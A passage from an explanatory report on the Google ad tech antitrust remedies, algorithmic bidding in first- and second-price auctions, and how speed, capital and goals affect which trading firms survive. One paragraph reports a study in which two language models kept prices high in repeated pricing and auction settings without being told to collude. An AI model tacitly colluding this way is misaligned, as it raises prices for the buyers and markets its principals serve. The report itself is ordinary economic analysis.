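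Brinkema disagreed and refused to order a sale on September 2, 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and that rules on Google's behavior could achieve the same result. The rules will last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. Montoya, a critic of the decision, notes that the government presented evidence that Google invented a new tactic whenever it gave up an old one. If Google does so again, the rules could remove specific advantages but leave its overall advantage in place.

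Google will have to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. AdX must also send real-time bids to other companies' ad servers, and the order restricts bidding that favors Google's own products, according to the Department of Justice (2026). These rules apply to Google Ads, which used Bernanke, but not to DV360, which used Poirot.

The government and Google submitted a draft judgment on October 2 but disagreed about much of it. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that the government wanted Google to open its exchange to rivals within six months, while Google asked for 12 months, and up to 24 for publishers outside the US. The judge had not signed the draft by October 6.

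Publishers are also seeking damages in New York, where a judge has allowed $3.2 billion in claims to go to jury trials, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). The judge had already ruled that Google could not dispute the findings on the four practices, but the publishers still have to prove how much those practices cost them. According to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*, the publishers have opposed Google's request to pause the trial, arguing that its appeal won't disrupt their case. The trials may produce better estimates of how Google's rules affected other companies than the existing court record does.

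### Learning to bid low

Economists asked whether ordinary first-price rules could lead independent programs to bid low together, while courts looked at Google's control of the auction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated repeated auctions between programs that use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. The programs settled on bids well below the item's value under first-price rules but not under second-price rules.

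A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how much each possible bid is worth. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (profit + *d* × best estimate − old estimate).

The number *d*, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives future profits. The formula contains no instruction to cooperate with a rival or to stop at a modest profit.

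Suppose two such programs each have a value of $1, must bid in steps of five cents, and are both bidding 30 cents. Each wins half the time, so each earns an average of 35 cents per auction. If one of them raises its bid under second-price rules, it wins and pays 30 cents, so all 13 bids from 35 to 95 cents earn 70 cents. Under first-price rules, it pays its own bid, so a bid of 35 cents earns 65 cents but a bid of 80 cents earns 20. Only the six bids from 35 to 60 cents earn more than continuing to bid 30 cents.

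Random experiments are therefore more likely to break up low bidding under second-price rules. Afterwards, a first-price winner's bids come back down because it pays less when it wins by a smaller margin, whereas a second-price winner has no such reason to lower its bid, since it pays the same whatever it bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that after a period of experimenting, the programs' bids tended to converge again at a lower level under first-price rules.

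In another version, the auction reported to each program the lowest bid that would have won, which reversed this result and made first-price bids highly competitive. The program could then update its estimates for every bid at once, including those it hadn't tried. For example, a program that valued the ad at $1 and lost with a bid of 30 cents against 35 could calculate that bidding 40 cents would have earned it 60. Google began giving bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions.

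These simulations had different results from those of Kolumbus and Nisan, whose programs paid surprisingly little under second-price rules and competed normally under first-price ones, but the programs also learned differently. Kolumbus and Nisan's programs compared their results with what other bids would have earned, which is roughly what the feedback lets a Q-learning program do. Their two bidders also had different values, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's had the same one.

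This makes it risky to generalize from either study. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), a later analysis of learning programs, stresses that the evidence for lower first-price revenue comes from particular versions of Q-learning in which both sides use the same method. Real advertisers use different software and disagree about what an impression is worth. Many programs also estimate the chance of winning at every bid, as Verizon Media's did, so they have much of the information that made the simulated bidders compete.

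*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) put two language models with equal values in repeated first-price auctions and told them the lowest winning bid after each round. In the paper's main experiments, on pricing, the models kept prices high without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how high. The researchers report that their findings extend to auctions. If so, feedback that makes Q-learning programs compete may not be enough to make language models do the same.

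In the field data, by contrast, prices on Xandr started too high after the switches and drifted back toward their old level, with no sign of a collapse below it. But the data cover only a few months after each switch, and programs might need longer to learn to bid low together.

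## Whether selection acts on goals or on speed and capital

Last Look doubled the shoe shop's share of auctions without changing the shop's goal. Speed and capital can also help a trading firm grow without changing its goal, so a firm's growth doesn't show that its goal was the cause. No trading dataset records what a program is meant to achieve, so researchers can measure selection on speed but not on goals. Indirect evidence suggests that successful firms accept tight risk limits, and that a modest difference in speed can matter more than a large difference in caution.

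### Four kinds of firm

Suppose trading firms are either fast or slow, and each either tries to earn as much as possible or stops for the day after earning $20,000. The table gives invented daily profits for firms that are otherwise identical.

| | No stopping point | Stops at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Slow | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A fast firm that could earn $50,000 a day loses $30,000 if it stops at $20,000, while a slow firm that earns $10,000 loses nothing because it never reaches that limit. If every fast firm has an unbounded aim and every slow firm a bounded one, an observer who sees only their profits can't tell how much of the gap comes from speed.

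The data from real markets compare fast firms with slow ones. The Stockholm records include a few firms whose speed rank changed while their goals presumably didn't. We lack a comparison between firms with the same speed and different goals. Tournaments equalize speed, but their programs differ in method rather than in goals, and an autobidder's written target rarely shows how much would satisfy its advertiser.

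One argument that selection acts on speed and capital is that firms' advantages last whether they trade aggressively or passively. In the E-mini, Baron and colleagues found that an extra percentage point of return in one month was followed by an extra 0.72 points in the next among aggressive firms and 0.73 among passive ones. They suggest that skill, technology or both could explain this. Firms with a higher speed rank also tended to earn higher profits in all three groups, although the link was about two and a half times as strong for aggressive firms as for passive ones.

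The opposing argument is that goals matter indirectly, because a firm has to want more profit before it will pay for speed. Suppose a faster connection costs $5,000 a day and would make the slow firm in the table fast. With no stopping point, the firm would gain $35,000 a day after paying for the connection. A firm that stops at $12,000 would earn only $2,000 more, which is less than the connection costs, so it wouldn't buy it. Selection on speed would then also be selection on goals, and a study that compared only equally fast firms would miss most of the effect of goals.

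### Firms that turned down a faster connection

If ambitious firms buy speed and modest ones don't, the modest firms should lose ground. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2013) studied a faster connection that the Stockholm exchange offered in September 2012. By early December, 19 of the 58 trading accounts with servers beside the exchange's had the new connection.

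The researchers compared four weeks before the launch with four weeks in October. Every trade has an aggressive side and a passive side, so they calculated a separate share for each. The last column of the table is the average of the two changes.

| Change in share of trading (points) | Aggressive side | Passive side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the faster connection | +1.4 | +2.3 | +1.85 |
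| Had a server but didn't buy | +3.4 | −2.3 | +0.55 |
| No server at the exchange | −4.8 | 0 | −2.4 |

Accounts that declined the upgrade lost passive trading to those that took it, but they gained more in aggressive trading than they lost. Their aggressive orders also predicted price changes better than before, while those of the upgraded accounts predicted them worse. Brogaard and colleagues think the accounts without the upgrade moved into trading that depends less on speed, such as trading on news about companies or the economy.

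A refusal to buy speed is a poor sign of a modest goal. According to the final version of *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015), most of the traders who bought speed were market makers. If buying speed revealed an unbounded goal, market makers would have to want more profit than the traders who took liquidity from them. It is more likely that speed was worth more to market makers.

The slowest accounts lost share in aggressive trading, which fits the case for speed, but they kept their share of the passive side, about 62%. Four weeks is also a short time, and the figures measure trading, not profit. The researchers knew which accounts had the new connection only as of December 3, so some of the buyers may have upgraded after the October trades. On September 27, the exchange also began letting traders change the price of an existing order, which could have affected the accounts' shares of trading.

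### Are position limits bounded aims?

The most successful trading firms do limit themselves in one respect, the size of their positions. HFT firms in the E-mini kept to clear maximum positions, sometimes exactly 100 or 200 contracts. They also ended the day with almost no contracts, a median of 49 for aggressive firms and about 10 for passive firms. As a share of the day's trading, the medians were 0.4% and 0.1%.

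Baron and colleagues selected firms partly for their small positions, so their sample would exclude a successful firm that took large ones. But the cutoff for end-of-day positions was 5% of daily volume, and most firms were far below it. The researchers concluded that tight control of positions was "an active goal of HFTs."

A cap on positions limits losses much more than it limits profit. Each contract was worth about $50,000, so 200 contracts were worth $10 million. If the index moved 1% against a firm holding that many, the firm would lose $100,000, which is more than the average aggressive firm earned in a day and about eight days' revenue for the average passive firm. Yet the average HFT firm traded about 36,000 contracts a day, enough to buy and sell 200 contracts 90 times. Baron and colleagues report that Virtu told investors it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. This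 caution didn't stop Virtu from growing and buying a major rival.

The Stockholm upgrade is some evidence that these limits serve a larger aim. Brogaard and colleagues found that after market makers got the faster connection, they held larger positions and brought them back to zero less often. A faster firm can get out of a position more easily, so the same position is less risky. A firm that wanted small positions for their own sake would have no reason to loosen its limits when large positions became safer.

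However, the limits may not have been the most profitable ones. A calculated optimum would rarely be exactly 100 contracts, so a cap like this looks more like a rule of thumb. Firms that used such rules still earned high returns in a very competitive market, which Alchian's account allows for.

In Stockholm, firms with tighter limits on their positions tended to earn more revenue. Baron and colleagues divided each firm's largest position during the day by its trading volume, so a higher ratio indicates looser limits. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio was associated with about 21,000 kronor less revenue a day, more than the 15,000-kronor gap between the second-to-fifth fastest firms and slower ones. But firms that trade more have a lower ratio for the same position and also tend to earn more, so trading volume may explain part of the result.

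Position limits can make a cautious firm look aggressive. A market maker that has bought up to its cap may need to sell immediately by taking liquidity. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality*, a study of futures accounts, reports higher rates of aggressive trading when HFT firms reduce their positions. Anyone who sorts firms by how often they take liquidity would count these orders as aggressive, although firms place them to reduce risk.

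### How much a cautious bettor loses

Economists have studied selection among traders by asking who ends up with the wealth if everyone keeps reinvesting. The simplest case is a bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes the same fraction *f* of its wealth on each one. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

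*g* = 0.55 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 × ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is highest at *f* = 0.10, where its slope, 0.55/(1 + *f*) − 0.45/(1 − *f*), is zero. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake the fraction that gives the fastest growth. The table shows four bettors who each start with $1,000 and win exactly 275 of 500 bets.

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 500 bets |
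|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | $6,530 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.50% | $12,230 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.01% | $933 |
| 30% | 3% | −1.6% | $0.30 |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky bettors win enormous sums. A bettor who wanted the highest average wealth would stake everything every time, and would have a 0.25% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

Betting too cautiously costs a bettor much less than betting too recklessly. The 5% bettor's wealth halves relative to the 10% bettor's about every 550 bets, while the 30% bettor's halves relative to the 5% bettor's about every 35. Luck also hides the cost of caution for a long time. After 550 bets, the 5% bettor is still ahead of the 10% bettor more than a quarter of the time.

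A small advantage in speed can make up for this caution. If the 5% bettor is fast enough to place a third more bets than the 10% bettor, both bettors' wealth grows at the same rate. In Stockholm, the fastest firm traded more than three times as much as a firm outside the top five. Capital can also protect a cautious bettor, though not forever. If the 5% bettor starts with 100 times as much money as the 10% bettor, the 10% bettor will typically need about 3,700 bets to catch up.

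Selection also works faster when there are more independent bets per day. At one per trading day, 550 bets take more than two years, but at 100 a day they take less than six days. HFT firms trade thousands of times a day, but many of these trades depend on the same price movements, so the firms make far fewer independent bets.

### Which traders survive

Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended this reasoning to a whole market in 1992. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses the same kind of market to study traders that learn. The market has one security for each possible outcome, which pays $1 if that outcome happens. Each trader divides its wealth among the securities, and the traders' combined demand sets the prices.

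Both traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel when we compare their wealth. Suppose one trader puts 55% of its wealth on an outcome and another puts 52.5% on it. If the outcome happens, the first trader's wealth rises relative to the second's by a factor of 55/52.5. Over many rounds, a trader that divides its wealth in proportion to the true probabilities gains on every trader that divides its wealth differently. The 10% bettor divides its wealth this way, because it ends each bet with either 110% or 90% of its wealth, a ratio of 55 to 45.

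Easley and colleagues measure a trader's "regret," which is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed division would have produced in hindsight. They prove that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. Even a trader that learns well may not survive. With two outcomes, a trader that has to learn the odds from scratch eventually loses almost all of its share to a rival that knew them from the start, but ever more slowly. Its wealth relative to the rival's roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

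In these theorems, a trader "vanishes" when its share of total wealth goes to zero, even if it never goes bankrupt. A bettor who stops at $10,000 can keep the money forever, but their share shrinks toward zero if their rivals' wealth keeps growing. Measured by wealth share, the theory supports Enke's view that modest traders lose, but a modest firm can last under Alchian's criterion of staying profitable.

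Which part of a trader's goal affects its survival depends on what else it can choose. When everyone reinvests the same fraction of wealth, as in the basic 1992 model, the Kelly rule wins and more cautious traders lose share. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that this changes when traders also decide how much to save, because a cautious trader with accurate beliefs can make up for its smaller bets by saving more. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that survival then depends entirely on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, provided that traders can trade every risk. A firm that paid out everything above a modest target would behave like an impatient trader and lose share, but a firm that only disliked risk would not necessarily do so.

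These results also show why a firm's bets don't reveal its goal. A trader who knows the true odds may stake 5% out of caution, but 5% is also the Kelly stake for someone who thinks the chance of winning is 52.5%. A 20% stake could come from greed or from a belief that the chance is 60%. Selection would affect two traders with the same stake in the same way, even if one has an unusual goal and the other has misjudged the odds.

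### Where the theorems stop applying

The 2006 result fails if there are risks that nobody can trade, which economists call an incomplete market. Attitudes to risk can then affect survival, and the market may not favor the traders with the most accurate beliefs. Real markets are incomplete. For example, a trading firm can't buy a security that pays out when a rival becomes faster. In a later paper, Blume and Easley set out to show that even in complete markets, the survival conditions published in 1992, 2000 and 2006 are necessary but not sufficient.

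The theorems also assume that no trader is large enough to consider its own effect on prices. This is doubtful where a few firms dominate, as in the London races. A large firm could gain share by giving up some profit to make its rivals lose more, as in Schaffer's model.

The Kelly calculation also assumes that traders can keep increasing their bets as they grow richer. A firm with a cap of 200 contracts isn't doing this. It may have run out of good trades at that size, in which case more capital would add little profit, and a rival that paid out its earnings would not fall behind. The calculation would then exaggerate how much share a modest firm loses.

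Diminishing returns are also why profit maximizers eventually go bankrupt in Dutta and Radner's model. As a firm's reserves grow, an extra dollar kept in the firm becomes worth less than a dollar paid to its owner, so the owner pays out everything above a certain level and the reserves stop growing. Near bankruptcy, the owner chooses projects as if only survival mattered, which delays bankruptcy but doesn't prevent it.

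Finally, Easley and colleagues mostly assume that the odds don't change, but they may. A trader that has almost ruled out a possibility can lose money for a long time if that possibility later becomes true. The researchers propose keeping the trader from ever becoming too certain, which costs it only a fixed amount if the odds stay the same. In a changing market, a trader that stays somewhat uncertain can therefore outlast one that relies entirely on past experience.

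### A study that could separate goals from speed

Researchers could start with the records regulators already have. A firm with a daily profit target should stop trading after a good morning, and many of its days should end just above the target. A firm with a loss limit should stop after a bad morning. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, lets regulators ask firms to describe their trading algorithms and the limits on them, so a regulator could check these patterns against the firms' documents. The results would have to cover every program an owner runs.

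This would identify firms with stopping points, but those firms might also differ from others in skill or capital. An experiment could avoid the problem by assigning goals at random. Traders in Aldrich and López Vargas's laboratory market could pay for a faster link. A new version could let half the participants keep all of their profit and the other half keep it only up to a fixed amount per session. Everyone would start with the same capital and carry it over between sessions.

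The researchers would then split each half again. Some participants would receive a fast or slow link by lottery, which would fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section. The others would decide whether to buy the fast link. If participants with a limit kept pace when the lottery assigned speed but fell behind when they had to buy it, goals would be affecting results through speed. If they fell behind equally either way, the limit itself would be responsible. The test should include several limits, because one that nobody reaches would make goals look irrelevant and a very low one would guarantee that they matter.

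A trading firm could run a similar test in a real market by giving copies of one program equal capital and randomly assigning their speeds and profit limits. At the median E-mini firm's Sharpe ratio of 4.3, the standard deviation of daily returns is about 3.7 times their average, so detecting a 20% difference in average profit between two groups would take roughly 5,300 account-days of trading per group, even if each account's daily results were independent. With 20 accounts in each of the four groups, the test would last just over a year.
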